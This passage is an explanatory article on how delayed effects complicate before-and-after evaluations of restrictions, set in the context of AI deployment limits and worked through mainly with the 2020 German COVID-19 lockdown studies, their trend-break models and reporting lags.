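# Delayed effects and the evaluation of AI deployment restrictions: lessons from the 2020 COVID-19 lockdown studies

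## How a before-and-after study allows for a delayed effect

In a staged deployment restriction, a company or government limits who may use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or what the system will do, and tightens or lifts the limit in steps. Examples include Italy's suspension of the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023, the two limits on Grok (the chatbot on the social network X) that took effect within a week in January 2026, and the limits on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in the same year. The aim is usually to reduce misuse, such as fraud, fake sexual images of real people or computer break-ins. The simplest check is to count incidents before and after the restriction.

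The number of recorded incidents rarely changes on the day a restriction takes effect, because someone has to suffer the harm, notice it and report it, and then a company or public office has to record the report. If incidents drop three weeks later, the restriction may or may not be the reason. If they haven't dropped by then, the restriction may have failed, or it may be too early to tell.

Epidemiologists and economists faced the same questions in the spring of 2020, when case counts kept rising after governments ordered COVID-19 lockdowns. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before any controls, and that distancing measures typically took at least nine days to show an effect. Cases could double three times in those nine days, an eightfold increase. Comparing the nine days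 before a lockdown with the nine days after it would therefore have made lockdowns appear to spread the disease.

That comparison goes wrong because it treats the earlier count as a guide to what would have happened without the restriction. Nobody observes this counterfactual, so an evaluator has to estimate it, either by extending the earlier trend or by watching a comparison group of people or places that the restriction did not cover.

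### From the restriction to the record

The response lag is the time between when a restriction starts and when its effect appears in the recorded data. It includes the time it takes for behaviour to change, for harm to result from behaviour, for someone to notice the harm, and for someone to record it.

On the first day of a lockdown, people meet fewer others but still infect members of their own household. Those who caught the virus the day before have no symptoms yet. Some days later they fall ill, seek a test and wait for the result, and a laboratory or health office then reports the case for the official count. In *Measuring the impact of the German public shutdown*, Hartl, Wälde and Weber (2020) allowed five days for symptoms to appear, one or two to get a test and one or two more for the report.

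Some of these steps depend on rules rather than the virus. From 13 March 2020 the United Kingdom told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. The British lag therefore included the time from first symptoms to hospital, which Pellis and colleagues put at 5.1 days on average. The same interval was 4.4 days in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore. A government that changed its testing rule during a lockdown would also have changed the lag.

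Part of the lag is the reporting delay, the time between an event and its entry in the records, and many evaluators in 2020 guessed its length. *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (2020), a German modelling study, assumed that two or three days passed between symptoms and a test result. *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* (2020) measured the interval from symptoms to report in official German case data and found a mean of 6.71 days and a median of 5. The standard deviation was 6.19 days, nearly as large as the mean, so many cases were reported very late. The delay also varied by county and age group and changed over time.

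AI misuse passes through the same four steps, but their timing is harder to estimate. For example, a company might switch off a voice-cloning feature because fraudsters use it to imitate people's relatives on the telephone. The fraudsters lose the feature that day, but some can keep using saved recordings for a while. A victim may realise the call was fraudulent within an hour, or only when the bank statement comes. The report then goes to the bank, the police or the company, which keep separate records and update them at different speeds.

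Evaluators of the 2020 lockdowns could draw on the time from infection to symptoms, a biological quantity that researchers could measure in travellers without studying any lockdown. Misuse of an AI system has no such fixed stage. A new filter could change a company's log of blocked requests within minutes, but it might take a year or more to affect a count of prosecutions. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the lag from data on the specific harm and the record used to track it.

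### Where 5 to 11 days comes from

A lag window is the range of response lags that an evaluator accepts as consistent with an effect. For the 2020 lockdowns, that window was often about 5 to 11 days. This range comes from several early estimates, many of which covered only the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms.

Lauer, Grantz and colleagues (2020), in *The Incubation Period of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, collected 181 cases that health authorities had confirmed before 24 February 2020 outside Hubei, the Chinese province where the outbreak began. Of these patients, 161 had lived in or travelled to Wuhan, the province's capital, so for most of them the dates of arrival and departure limited when they could have caught the virus. The team fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, and estimated a median incubation period of 5.1 days, with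 a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 5.8. They also estimated that fewer than 2.5 per cent of infected people would show symptoms within 2.2 days, and that 97.5 per cent of those who develop symptoms would do so within 11.5 days.

The 11.5-day estimate is much less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 8.2 to 15.6 days, and it depends on which cases are included. The estimate was 9.2 days for the 73 patients detected inside mainland China and 14.7 days for the 108 detected elsewhere, where the interval reached 22.6 days. Publicly reported cases may also overrepresent severe illness, which could have a different incubation period from mild illness.

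Other teams reached similar but not identical estimates. Backer, Klinkenberg and Wallinga (2020), in *Incubation period of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) infections among travellers from Wuhan*, found a mean incubation period of 6.4 days from 88 cases, with 95 per cent of incubation periods between 2.1 and 11.1 days. A later systematic review, *The incubation period during the pandemic of COVID-19*, found studies with means from 5.0 to 7.4 days, and one with a 95th percentile above 16 days.

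The range of 5 to 11 days runs roughly from the middle of the incubation distribution to near its end. That is a reasonable summary of what people knew in early 2020, but it is a slightly odd response lag, because someone who falls ill on day 5 has not yet been tested. Allowing a few days for testing and reporting moves the lower end up to 7 or 8 days, which is about the lag that evaluators used for Germany.

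Lags measured from case counts tend to fall at the upper end of the window or beyond it. *Influence of population mobility on the novel coronavirus disease (COVID-19) epidemic* found that daily cases in five cities of Hubei dropped between the 9th and 12th day of lockdown, and estimated a lag of 11 to 12 days between people's movements and the resulting diagnoses. *Time to Rt < 1 for COVID-19 public health lockdown measures* reported that Singapore's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, began to fall only after about 14 days of lockdown. Compliance there was high, so slow compliance is unlikely to explain the delay.

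Alfano and Ercolano (2020) made the widest early comparison in *Shut it down*, using 79 days of data for 200 countries, up to 9 April 2020. They related each day's new cases to the previous day's total and to whether the country had a lockdown. They expected a delay, citing the 11.5-day figure from Lauer and colleagues, so they repeated the estimate for lockdowns at least 10, 12, 14, 18 and 20 days old. Worldwide, countries with any lockdown had 147 fewer new cases a day than the model would otherwise predict. The difference was 381 for lockdowns at least 10 days old and 1,043 for those at least 20 days old.

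For Europe alone, the association changed from more cases to fewer as the delay lengthened. Lockdowns, however recent, were associated with 533 more new cases a day. With a delay of 10 days or more, the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. At 12 days there were 149 fewer cases a day, a weakly significant result, and at 20 days there were 1,060 fewer. The initial increase is easy to explain, since European governments imposed lockdowns when the virus was already spreading fast. The journal version, *The Efficacy of Lockdown Against COVID-19* (2020), also placed the effect at around 10 days after the measure and found it still growing at day 20.

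No single lag describes an effect that grows in this way. Infections compound, so preventing one today means several fewer in a fortnight. Some of the growth may also come from how the two economists sorted the countries. Only those that had locked down by about 20 March could have a lockdown at least 20 days old when the data ended, so the later estimates depend on countries that locked down early, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

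A study that accepts a wide range of lags, say 5 to 20 days, is more likely to credit a restriction with a slowdown it did not cause. Suppose growth in a 60-day series slows on one date, which is unrelated to the restriction and equally likely to be any of the 60. If the whole window of accepted lags lies inside the series, a window of 5 to 11 days will include the slowdown by chance 12 per cent of the time (7 days out of 60), while a window of 5 to 20 days will include it 27 per cent of the time (16 days out of 60).

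### Putting the lag into the equation

Most of the lockdown evaluations used some form of interrupted time series, a design that fits a trend before an intervention and tests whether its level or slope changes afterwards. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for measures that start at a clearly defined time. They also insist that the evaluator write down the expected form of the effect beforehand, whether a jump, a change of slope or both, and call this an essential step that studies often omit. In a *Corrigendum* (2020) the same three researchers gave the equation as

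Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ is the outcome at time T, for instance the number of cases on that day. T₀ is the date of the intervention, and Xₜ is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₀ is the level at the start of the series, and β₁ is the slope before the intervention. β₂ is the change in level at the intervention, and β₃ is the change in slope. The counterfactual is the pre-intervention line extended past T₀, β₀ + β₁T, as *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* shows in a diagram of the same model. The estimated effect at any later date is the gap between the fitted line and the counterfactual, β₂ + β₃(T − T₀).

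The meaning of β₂ depends on subtracting T₀ in the last term. If Xₜ multiplies T alone, β₂ is the gap between the two lines at day zero of the series, which may be weeks before the intervention. *The effect of lockdown on the COVID-19 epidemic in Brazil* (2020) describes its slope term as time multiplied by the before-or-after indicator, without the subtraction. The paper gives the expected sign of β₂ as positive because the effect would be late. In that form, however, β₂ is automatically positive whenever the line bends downwards without a jump, since it then equals −β₃T₀. This problem does not affect the change in slope, on which the study's conclusions mainly rest.

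To allow for a lag of L days, the evaluator moves the trend break, the date at which the growth rate of the series changes, from T₀ to T₀ + L. Xₜ stays at 0 until that day, and the last term becomes β₃(T − T₀ − L)Xₜ. The days between the restriction and its expected effect now correctly count as "before", because the records for those days still reflect conditions before the restriction took effect. An evaluator can set the date of the break in advance, as here, or search the data for it.

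In the Brazilian study of four state capitals, the researchers instead kept the break at the start of lockdown, expected no immediate drop, and extended the observation period to 14 days after the lockdown ended. The slope of daily cases, on a logarithmic scale, turned downwards in all four cities. The change in slope stayed negative with extensions of 15 to 21 days, so the result did not depend on choosing 14. Testing increased during the same weeks, which would have added cases to the later counts and hidden some of any real fall.

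In *The Impact of China's Lockdown Policy on the Incidence of COVID-19*, Molefi, Tlhakanelo and colleagues (2021) analysed China's daily reported cases from 12 January to 30 March 2020 both with and without a delay. They first placed the break at 23 January, when the lockdown of Hubei began. They then moved it 14 days later, to 6 February, because they took 14 days as the longest incubation period. The paper reports the results as percentages, but they are the coefficients of a straight-line regression on daily cases, so they almost certainly mean cases a day.

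| | Break at 23 January | Break at 6 February |
|---|---|---|
| Days of data before the break | 11 | 25 |
| Slope before the break (cases a day, per day) | +11 | +163 |
| Change in level at the break (cases a day) | +2,746 | −207 (not significant) |
| Change in slope | −61 | −240 |
| Slope after the break | −50 | −77 |

Without the shift, the lockdown appears to add 2,746 cases a day immediately. No such jump took place on 23 January. The model produces one because reported cases in Hubei peaked about two weeks after the lockdown began, and a single straight line fitted to both the climb and the long decline has to start high. The counterfactual is also poor. It extends a line fitted to 11 days of data from the start of the epidemic, in which daily cases rise by 11 each day. Cases in a growing epidemic multiply, so they would soon exceed that line with or without a lockdown. Moving the break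 to 6 February removes the jump, and the estimate becomes a fall of 207 cases a day, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2,142 to a rise of 1,728.

The change in slope is negative with either break date, and Molefi and colleagues take this as evidence that the lockdown worked. It may well have, but almost any series that rises to a peak and then falls will show a negative change in slope if the break is near the peak, whatever caused the fall. The study also had no comparison group. In mid-February, China began counting people as cases based on symptoms alone, without a positive test. This added cases after both break dates, so the researchers consider their estimate conservative.

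### A worked example

Suppose that a harmful event happens 100 times a day until a restriction takes effect on day 0, when the number drops immediately to 50 a day. Each event enters the records a whole number of days after it happens, from 5 to 11, with each delay equally likely.

The recorded count stays at 100 through day 4 because every event recorded up to then happened before the restriction. On day 5, one of the seven days whose events make up the count comes after the restriction, and the count drops to 92.9. It then falls by about 7 a day until it reaches 50 on day 11.

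An evaluator who compares the ten days before the restriction with days 0 to 9 gets an average of 100 before and 89.3 after, a fall of only 10.7 per cent, although the restriction halved the harm. Starting the ten-day "after" period on day 5 gives a fall of 35 per cent, and starting it on day 8, the average delay, gives 45.7 per cent. The comparison shows the true fall of 50 per cent only if the period starts on day 11 or later. Even allowing for the correct average delay is not quite enough, because the delays vary and spread a sudden drop over a week. The evaluator therefore has to wait for the slowest reports or leave out the transition days.

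With the same numbers, a flat count on day 4 is no evidence against the restriction. If the count is still flat on day 15, that is evidence against it, but only if the events would otherwise have stayed at 100 and the records were kept in the same way throughout. If the number of users doubled over the same fortnight and misuse per user halved, the count would end where it began, even though the restriction would have prevented half of the harm.

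Suppose a second change happens on day 4, such as police arresting a gang or a rival product coming out. The restriction removes only 25 events a day, from day 0, and the second change removes another 25, from day 4. The restriction's effect appears in the records over days 5 to 11 and the second change's effect over days 9 to 15, so on days 9, 10 and 11 both are making the count fall.

| Day | Records if the restriction removes 50 on day 0 | Records if the restriction removes 25 on day 0 and another event removes 25 on day 4 |
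|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| 7 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 71.4 | 85.7 |
| 9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| 10 | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| 11 | 50 | 64.3 |
| 12 | 50 | 60.7 |
| 13 | 50 | 57.1 |
| 14 | 50 | 53.6 |
| 15 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who knew that the delays were spread evenly from 5 to 11 days could tell the two columns apart. In the right-hand column, the count falls by 3.6 a day at first, by 7.1 a day during the overlap, and then by 3.6 a day again. Those two changes in the rate of decline show that there was a second event. In practice they are hard to see, because daily counts also vary by chance. If the counted events are independent of one another, a daily count that averages 80 will typically vary by about nine in either direction, which is more than twice the 3.6 that the evaluator is looking for.

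Uncertainty about the delay is a bigger problem than noise. Suppose there was no second event, the restriction removed all 50, and the delays actually ran from 5 to 15 days, with 9, 10 and 11 days each twice as likely as any other. The records would then match the right-hand column exactly. The restriction removed 50 events a day under one explanation and 25 under the other, and an evaluator could not tell which was right with any amount of data from this one series. The evaluator can use timing to separate two changes this close together only if the noise is small and the distribution of delays is known precisely from some other source.

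### What else can move the count

The arrest on day 4 is a concurrent change, meaning something other than the restriction that alters the outcome at about the same time. Concurrent changes were common in 2020 because governments closed schools, banned gatherings and shut borders within days of each other. A cross-country analysis on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, estimated the effect of each policy with and without accounting for the other policies. Without accounting for them, every policy appeared to reduce infections, a conclusion described in the analysis as erroneous.

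People may also change their behaviour after a restriction is announced or expected but before it takes effect. This is called an anticipation effect, and it can bias the estimate in either direction. If fraudsters give up the voice-cloning feature when they read that it will close, part of the fall happens in the "before" period and the restriction looks weaker. If they rush to use the feature while they can, the "before" count rises and the restriction looks stronger.

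A comparison group deals with concurrent changes better than timing can, so long as those changes affect both groups alike. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a restricted group with the change in an unrestricted group over the same period. Staggered adoption, where different places or groups introduce the same restriction at different dates, provides several such comparisons. If a second product in the example also starts with 100 incidents a day and is affected by the arrests but not the restriction, its recorded incidents fall to 75 a day by day 15, while those of the restricted product fall to 50. The difference of 25 is the restriction's own effect. The analyst doesn't need to know the shape of the delay, only that it is the same for both products and that enough days have passed.

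This comparison works only if the fraudsters don't move to the second product. Displacement is the movement of restricted activity to another product, place or time, and it distorts the estimate when the activity moves into the comparison group. If 10 of the 25 frauds that the restriction stopped each day on the first product moved to the second, the second product would end at 85 frauds a day instead of 75. The comparison would then show a reduction of 35 frauds a day, when the true reduction across the two products was 15.

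## Germany, March 2020: a trend break seven days after the shutdown

On Friday 13 March 2020, German authorities decided to close schools and stop major sports events. Two weeks later, Hartl and colleagues asked whether this had already slowed the epidemic. They expected an effect in the case count after seven to eight days, on 20 or 21 March, based on assumed delays for incubation, testing and reporting. They searched the data for the date when growth slowed and found that it was 20 March.

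The prediction was persuasive because it was correct to the day, but it depended on a lag that the three economists had pieced together from assumptions. The shutdown was also only one of several things that changed in Germany that week. Researchers who later worked out when people had caught the virus found that infections had begun to slow before 13 March.

### Searching for the break

Hartl and colleagues used the cumulative number of confirmed cases from Johns Hopkins University, from 23 February to 27 March. They preferred it to the count of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, because some local offices sent the agency nothing at weekends and caught up on Mondays and Tuesdays. When cases grow by the same percentage every day, their logarithm follows a straight line, so a slowdown appears as a bend in the line. The model is

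yₜ = μ₀ + μ₁·1(t ≥ s) + γ₀t + γ₁·1(t ≥ b)(t − b + 1) + uₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of cumulative cases on day t. Each 1(…) equals 0 before the date in its brackets and 1 from that date on. The growth rate is γ₀ before the break on day b and γ₀ + γ₁ afterwards. The term with μ₁ allows for a jump in the level on 29 February (day s), which the economists had noticed in a plot of the data. The random error is uₜ.

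Hartl and colleagues had to estimate b, so they tried almost every date in the series. For each one, they fitted the whole model by ordinary regression and added up the squared gaps between the fitted line and the data. The date with the smallest total is the estimated trend break. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this date also makes the observed data most likely.

The best-fitting date for the break was 20 March. The fit was nearly as good for 19 and 21 March and much worse for every other date. Growth fell from 26.7 to 13.8 per cent a day, so cases doubled every 5.35 days instead of every 2.93. (These percentages are slopes of a logarithm. A slope of 0.267 converts to growth of 30.6 per cent a day, but the conversion doesn't affect the date.) By 27 March, eight days into the new slope, the old growth rate would have produced about 2.8 times as many cases as the new one.

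Trying every date makes it easier to find a break by chance, because some date would fit slightly better than the rest even if growth never changed. A standard significance test assumes that the researcher chose the date beforehand. Hartl and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but argue that it makes no difference here because the t-statistic for the change in slope is 8.2, and about 2 is usually enough for significance. That is good evidence that the growth of confirmed cases slowed, but not that it slowed on one particular day. The model allows only one change in slope, so the search would return a single date even if growth had been falling gradually for a week.

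In a follow-up on 14 April, Hartl and colleagues repeated the search with data up to 8 April. On 22 March the federal and state governments had agreed to ban gatherings of more than two people and to close restaurants and services such as hairdressers. The economists therefore expected another slowdown around 29 March. They found a break on 30 March, when growth fell from 13.6 to 5.8 per cent a day and the doubling time rose to 12.2 days.

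### Moving the lag

The search for trend breaks uses no information about policy. Only the assumed lag links the break to the shutdown, so a simple test is to change the lag and see which measure the break is then attributed to.

| Days counted back | From the break on 20 March | From the break on 30 March |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 March: schools and many shops close | 26 March: three days after the contact ban begins |
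| 5 | 15 March: Berlin and Schleswig-Holstein close museums, cinemas and gyms | 25 March: two days after the contact ban begins |
| 7 | 13 March: decision to close schools | 23 March: contact ban begins |
| 8 | 12 March: Chancellor Merkel's televised appeal to avoid social contact | 22 March: governments agree on the contact ban |
| 11 | 9 March: organisers cancel large events | 19 March: some states are still closing shops |
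| 12 | 8 March: health minister recommends cancelling large events | 18 March: some states are still closing shops |
| 14 | 6 March: before any of these measures | 16 March: schools and many shops close |

With the usual lag of 5 to 11 days, the cause of the earlier break would fall between 9 and 15 March. That period includes the cancelled events, Merkel's appeal and the decision to close schools, and the data on confirmed cases cannot show which of them mattered. Germans were also watching news reports of overwhelmed hospitals in Bergamo, Italy, and many had started to work from home without a government order. Hartl and colleagues mention media coverage and write that the break could reflect changes in individual behaviour as well as policy.

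The seven-day lag in the study runs from the decision to close schools, but the schools closed on Monday 16 March, only four days before the break. Four days is shorter than the typical incubation period, even before adding time for testing and reporting. The closures could have caused a break on 20 March only through an anticipation effect, if families began to keep apart as soon as they heard the decision.

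The window for the 30 March break runs from 19 to 25 March, and the contact ban is the only large national measure that began in it. Attributing this break to the ban is therefore safer, but it still depends on the choice of window. With a lag of 14 days, the 30 March break would instead be attributed to the school and shop closures, and the earlier break would trace back to a date before any measure in the table.

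Lags longer than eight days are quite plausible here, partly because the economists used cumulative cases. A cumulative count includes all the old cases, so it responds slowly to a change in the new ones. If cumulative cases have been growing by 26.7 per cent a day and daily new cases suddenly stop increasing, the cumulative count still grows by 21 per cent on the first day, and its growth does not fall below 13.8 per cent until the fourth. A later study of German infections found that the two breaks in March came two days later in the cumulative series than in the series of new infections. Adding two days to the lag of seven or eight puts the cause of the 20 March break at 10 or 11 March, before both Merkel's appeal and the decision on schools.

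### Estimating the delay inside an epidemic model

Jonas Dehning, Viola Priesemann and colleagues tried to estimate the delay rather than assume it. Their paper, *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions*, uses an SIR model, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Each infected person infects λ others a day, and a fraction μ of infected people recover or go into isolation each day. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at the rate λ − μ. The model lets λ change at up to three points, each time over a few days, and new infections enter the case count after a delay of D days.

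With data up to 21 April, the team estimated that λ fell from 0.43 to 0.25 around 6 March, to 0.15 around 15 March and to 0.09 around 23 March. Daily growth fell from 30 per cent to 12, then 2, and finally −3. They linked these changes to the cancelled events, the closure of schools and shops, and the contact ban. They concluded that all three sets of measures were needed, because infections were still growing exponentially until the contact ban. The estimated delay D was 11.4 days, and each change needed another three days to take full effect, so a measure took about two weeks to show in the case count.

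The analysis was Bayesian, so the team gave each unknown a prior, a probability distribution describing what they believed before seeing the data. They centred the priors for the change points on the policy dates of 9, 16 and 23 March, with a standard deviation of three days for the first and one day for the other two. The one-day priors made it very unlikely that the estimates of 15 and 23 March would fall far from the policy dates, so their agreement with those dates is weak evidence that the policies worked.

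The delay of 11.4 days depends on the same priors. Case counts alone cannot distinguish an early change in behaviour with a long delay from a later change with a short one, because both can produce the same bend. When the team fitted a simpler model without change points to data from 2–15 March, they got a delay of 8.6 days and noted that it mostly reflected their prior of 8. The estimate rose to 11.4 only in the model whose priors placed changes close to the policy dates. That model could barely move the dates, so it probably fitted the data mostly by adjusting the delay.

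The team tried wider priors for both the dates and the delay, and the growth rates hardly changed. The number of change points was less certain, because a model with two change points fitted nearly as well as one with three (scores of 796 and 787, where lower is better, each with a standard error of 17). In the two-change model, growth fell from 30 to 11 to −3 per cent, and the last change began in mid-March and took longer to complete. If that model is right, the epidemic could have begun to shrink without a separate effect from the contact ban.

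### Dating the infections

By summer the Robert Koch Institute had published case records that gave the day many patients fell ill. Thomas Wieland used them in *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* to estimate when each person had caught the virus. Of the 193,467 reported cases, 70 per cent had a date of first symptoms, from which he subtracted five days for incubation. For the rest, he estimated the reporting delay from the patient's age, sex and county, the weekday and the date of the report, then subtracted both that delay and the five days from the report date.

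He then searched the daily infections from 15 February to 31 May for trend breaks, without using the policy dates. His method was similar to Hartl and colleagues', but it allowed up to five breaks and penalised each extra one. Daily infections grew by 22.9 per cent a day until 8 March. They then fell by 1.3 per cent a day until 24 March, by 5.4 per cent a day until 19 April, and by 3.0 per cent a day after that.

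Going by these dates, infections had stopped growing a week before schools closed and two weeks before the contact ban. Wieland attributed this to the cancelled events and voluntary changes in behaviour, and found no effect of the school closures. He questioned whether the later measures were needed, partly because the later break did not match the start of the contact ban and did not appear in his series of reproduction numbers.

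His own estimates for the contact ban are more favourable than that. The break came on 24 March (confidence interval 23 to 25 March), one day after the ban began. The daily rate of decline rose from 1.3 to 5.4 per cent, which cut the time infections take to halve from about 53 days to 13. The break may have had another cause, but a one-day mismatch is no reason to rule out the ban, because the infection dates are only accurate to within several days.

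Subtracting the same five days from everyone is also rather crude, since incubation periods vary. Küchenhoff, Günther and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the early COVID-19 epidemic curve in Germany by regression models*, instead used back-projection, which uses the whole distribution of incubation periods to estimate the series of infections that would have produced the observed dates of illness. They also found an early turning point. Infections grew by about 32 per cent a day until 5 March and by about 10 per cent a day from then until 10 March, then fell by 2 per cent a day until 27 March and by 6 per cent a day after that.

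Infections among people aged 80 and over kept growing until 25 March, about two weeks after the national total had stopped growing. Küchenhoff and colleagues suggest that younger travellers brought the virus to Germany and that it took longer to reach nursing homes. A break in the national series therefore mainly reflects the groups with the most recorded cases, and a restriction could still matter for a group whose infections were still growing after the total had stopped.

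A more recent reanalysis, *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025), also placed the first slowdown before any restrictions and attributed it to public awareness. It also found that the decline became about twice as fast shortly after the general lockdown.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Time from infection to report | Estimated breaks | Daily growth before and after each break |
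|---|---|---|---|
| Hartl and colleagues, with follow-up | 7 to 8 days, assumed | 20 and 30 March, in reported cases | 26.7%, 13.8%, 5.8% (cumulative cases) |
| *Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* | 11.4 days, estimated with priors | 6, 15 and 23 March | 30%, 12%, 2%, −3% |
| *Change points in the spread of COVID-19* | 5 days plus a reporting delay averaging 6.7 | 8 and 24 March, 19 April | 22.9%, −1.3%, −5.4%, −3.0% |
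| Küchenhoff and colleagues | Distribution with a median of 5.1 days, plus the reporting delay | 5, 10 and 27 March, 21 April | 32%, 10%, −2%, −6% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the length of the delay. Wieland's average of nearly 12 days is about four days longer than the lag that Hartl and colleagues used. Using it would move the cause of their earlier break from 12 or 13 March to 8 March, the date of Wieland's own first break. The cause of their later break, on 30 March, would fall on 18 March, six days before the 24 March break that Wieland found. The delay between symptoms and report changed during the epidemic, as Küchenhoff and colleagues emphasise, so no single shift can turn the curve of reports into the curve of infections.

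The Göttingen team estimated that infections grew until 23 March, while the other two reconstructions showed them falling from about 8 or 10 March. The delay does not explain this difference. Dehning, Spitzner and colleagues replied in *Model-based and model-free characterization of epidemic outbreaks* (2020) that daily infections can fall for a while even when each infected person still infects more than one other person on average.

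Suppose 1,000 infected people each infect 0.43 others a day, which makes 430 new infections. If people suddenly cut their contacts and the rate drops to 0.25, new infections fall to 250 the next day. But the number of infected people is still growing by 12 per cent a day, so new infections are back at 430 after nearly five days. Someone who fits growth rates to daily infections could easily mistake the dip for the end of exponential growth.

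If each change is treated as sudden, the Göttingen estimates imply that daily infections just before 23 March were only about 10 to 20 per cent higher than just before 6 March. In Wieland's estimates, daily infections fell by about a fifth between 8 and 24 March. The estimates differ on whether the underlying growth rate was slightly above zero (2 per cent a day) or slightly below it (−1.3 per cent), and the claim that Germany needed the contact ban to stop exponential growth depends on that small difference.

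Dehning and colleagues refitted their model to dates of first symptoms and kept their conclusions. They also wrote that their method picks the most plausible of several causal explanations and does not prove causation in the strict sense. Küchenhoff and colleagues were not persuaded, because they thought the refitted results showed the reproduction number falling earlier than in the original paper, and that an SIR model with no age groups and a fixed reporting delay was too simple to settle the question. The dip appears in the model, but whether it occurred in Germany depends on how suddenly people changed their behaviour, which the case data don't show.

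All four analyses also depend on the number of tests. The number carried out by German laboratories nearly tripled, from 127,457 in the week of 9 March to 348,619 the following week, and then changed much less. The break on 20 March therefore came just as this rapid growth in testing ended. If confirmed cases had risen in proportion to tests, the slowdown in testing growth alone could have reduced the daily growth of cases by about 14 percentage points, slightly more than the fall that Hartl and colleagues found.

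The true effect was probably much smaller. Doctors tested people with symptoms who had been near a known case or in a high-risk area, so the number of tests rose partly because more people were ill. Wieland drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, arguing that extra tests uncovered infections that would have gone unrecorded, so the real decline must have been steeper than the recorded one. Dehning and colleagues considered testing steady enough in the weeks that mattered for their results. The public data did not link individual tests to individual cases, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

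### Comparing districts

Germany has 401 districts, and the epidemic reached them at different times. Glogowsky, Hansen and Schächtele (2020), in *How Effective Are Social Distancing Policies?*, used these differences to build a counterfactual. They counted a local outbreak as starting on the first day when a district had recorded ten cases within two weeks. A district that reached this point on 1 March had ten days of epidemic before Merkel's appeal on 12 March, and its cases over those days show how an outbreak grew without the national policies. A district that reached it on 10 March spent almost all of its first ten days under them. The difference between the two at the same stage of the outbreak is the estimated effect. Their regression is

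Yᵢₜ = Σₖ αₖ·1(k = days since the outbreak in district i) + Σⱼ βⱼ·1(j = t) + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome in district i on date t. Here it is cumulative cases by date of first symptoms, on a nearly logarithmic scale. The α terms describe the normal course of an outbreak. Each β measures how far districts on a given date departed from that course, compared with 11 March, the day before the appeal.

The first statistically significant effect appeared on 18 March, six days after the appeal. Glogowsky and colleagues estimated that by 2 April the policies had prevented 499,300 cases (95 per cent confidence interval 389,400 to 634,100), or 84 per cent of those that would otherwise have occurred. They put the reduction in deaths at 66 per cent, or about 5,400. The journal version, *How effective are social distancing policies?* (2021), has the same estimates.

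The comparison depends on districts with late outbreaks resembling those with early ones. Glogowsky and colleagues found no sign that outbreaks before 12 March grew faster or slower depending on when they had started. They also estimated no effect before the policies began, and their results held when they controlled for the number of tests. Travel, measured from mobile phone data, changed little before 12 March and fell by about 30 per cent after the closures of 16 March. This counts somewhat against Wieland's view that people had already changed their behaviour a week earlier, although phone data don't cover handwashing or cancelled football matches.

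However, the national policies took effect in every district on the same dates, so there was no unrestricted group afterwards. The β for 25 March includes everything that was different about Germany that day, including the closed schools, the contact ban and the news from Italy. The estimate of 84 per cent therefore assumes that, without the policies, Germans in late March would have behaved as they did in early March. Glogowsky and colleagues estimate that travel would have fallen by only 3.9 per cent without the policies, even as cases multiplied, which seems low. The design could also be applied to an AI product that a company restricts worldwide on one day, if misuse had started at different times in different countries, but it would have the same weakness.

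To separate the effect of one measure from another, an evaluator needs places that introduced them on different dates. In *The Covid-19 containment effects of public health measures*, Kosfeld, Mitze and colleagues used differences in timing of up to a week between German states. Their difference-in-differences method also allows for infections spreading between neighbouring districts. They estimated that contact restrictions reduced the growth of infections by nearly 14 percentage points and that school closures reduced it by 5.5. They found no significant additional effect from closing shops, museums and cinemas.

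Klaus Wälde worked on both this study and the original search for a trend break. He and his new co-authors describe national break tests as an indirect method that cannot separate one policy's effect from another's. Their alternative relies on very short gaps between states' closures. Berlin and Schleswig-Holstein, for example, closed museums and cinemas on 15 March, one day before Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia. Reporting delays in Germany varied by several days from patient to patient, so a head start of a day or two is hard to see in case data. The comparison also assumes that the early and late states did not differ in other ways, a general problem with staggered adoption.

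Other researchers using district-level data gave more credit to the early measures. Berlemann and Haustein, in *Right and Yet Wrong* (2020), modelled the spread within and between districts and found that only the first wave of measures, the ban on large events, had clearly helped to flatten the curve. They warned that the estimated effect of each wave depends on the measures already in place. Wieland, in a separate county-level analysis summarised by Kosfeld and colleagues, found that the curve had begun to flatten before the contact ban in nearly two thirds of counties. In one in eight, infections were already falling before the schools closed.

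## Spain and Italy, March 2020: slowdowns that began before lockdown, and delays of up to 19 days

In Spain, as in Germany, the growth of recorded COVID-19 cases first slowed too early for the strictest measures to be the cause. Growth had already dropped on 13–14 March 2020, before the national lockdown took effect on 15 March. In Italy, by contrast, the slowdown seemed to come late. Three economists estimated that the country's main lockdown took 19 days to affect the case count, far longer than the usual 5 to 11 days.

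Most estimates of the delay in these two countries fall between 6 and 19 days. The virus was the same, so the differences come mostly from which date each team assigned to each case, how quickly patients got a test, and which measure each team matched with which slowdown.

### Five slowdowns in Spain

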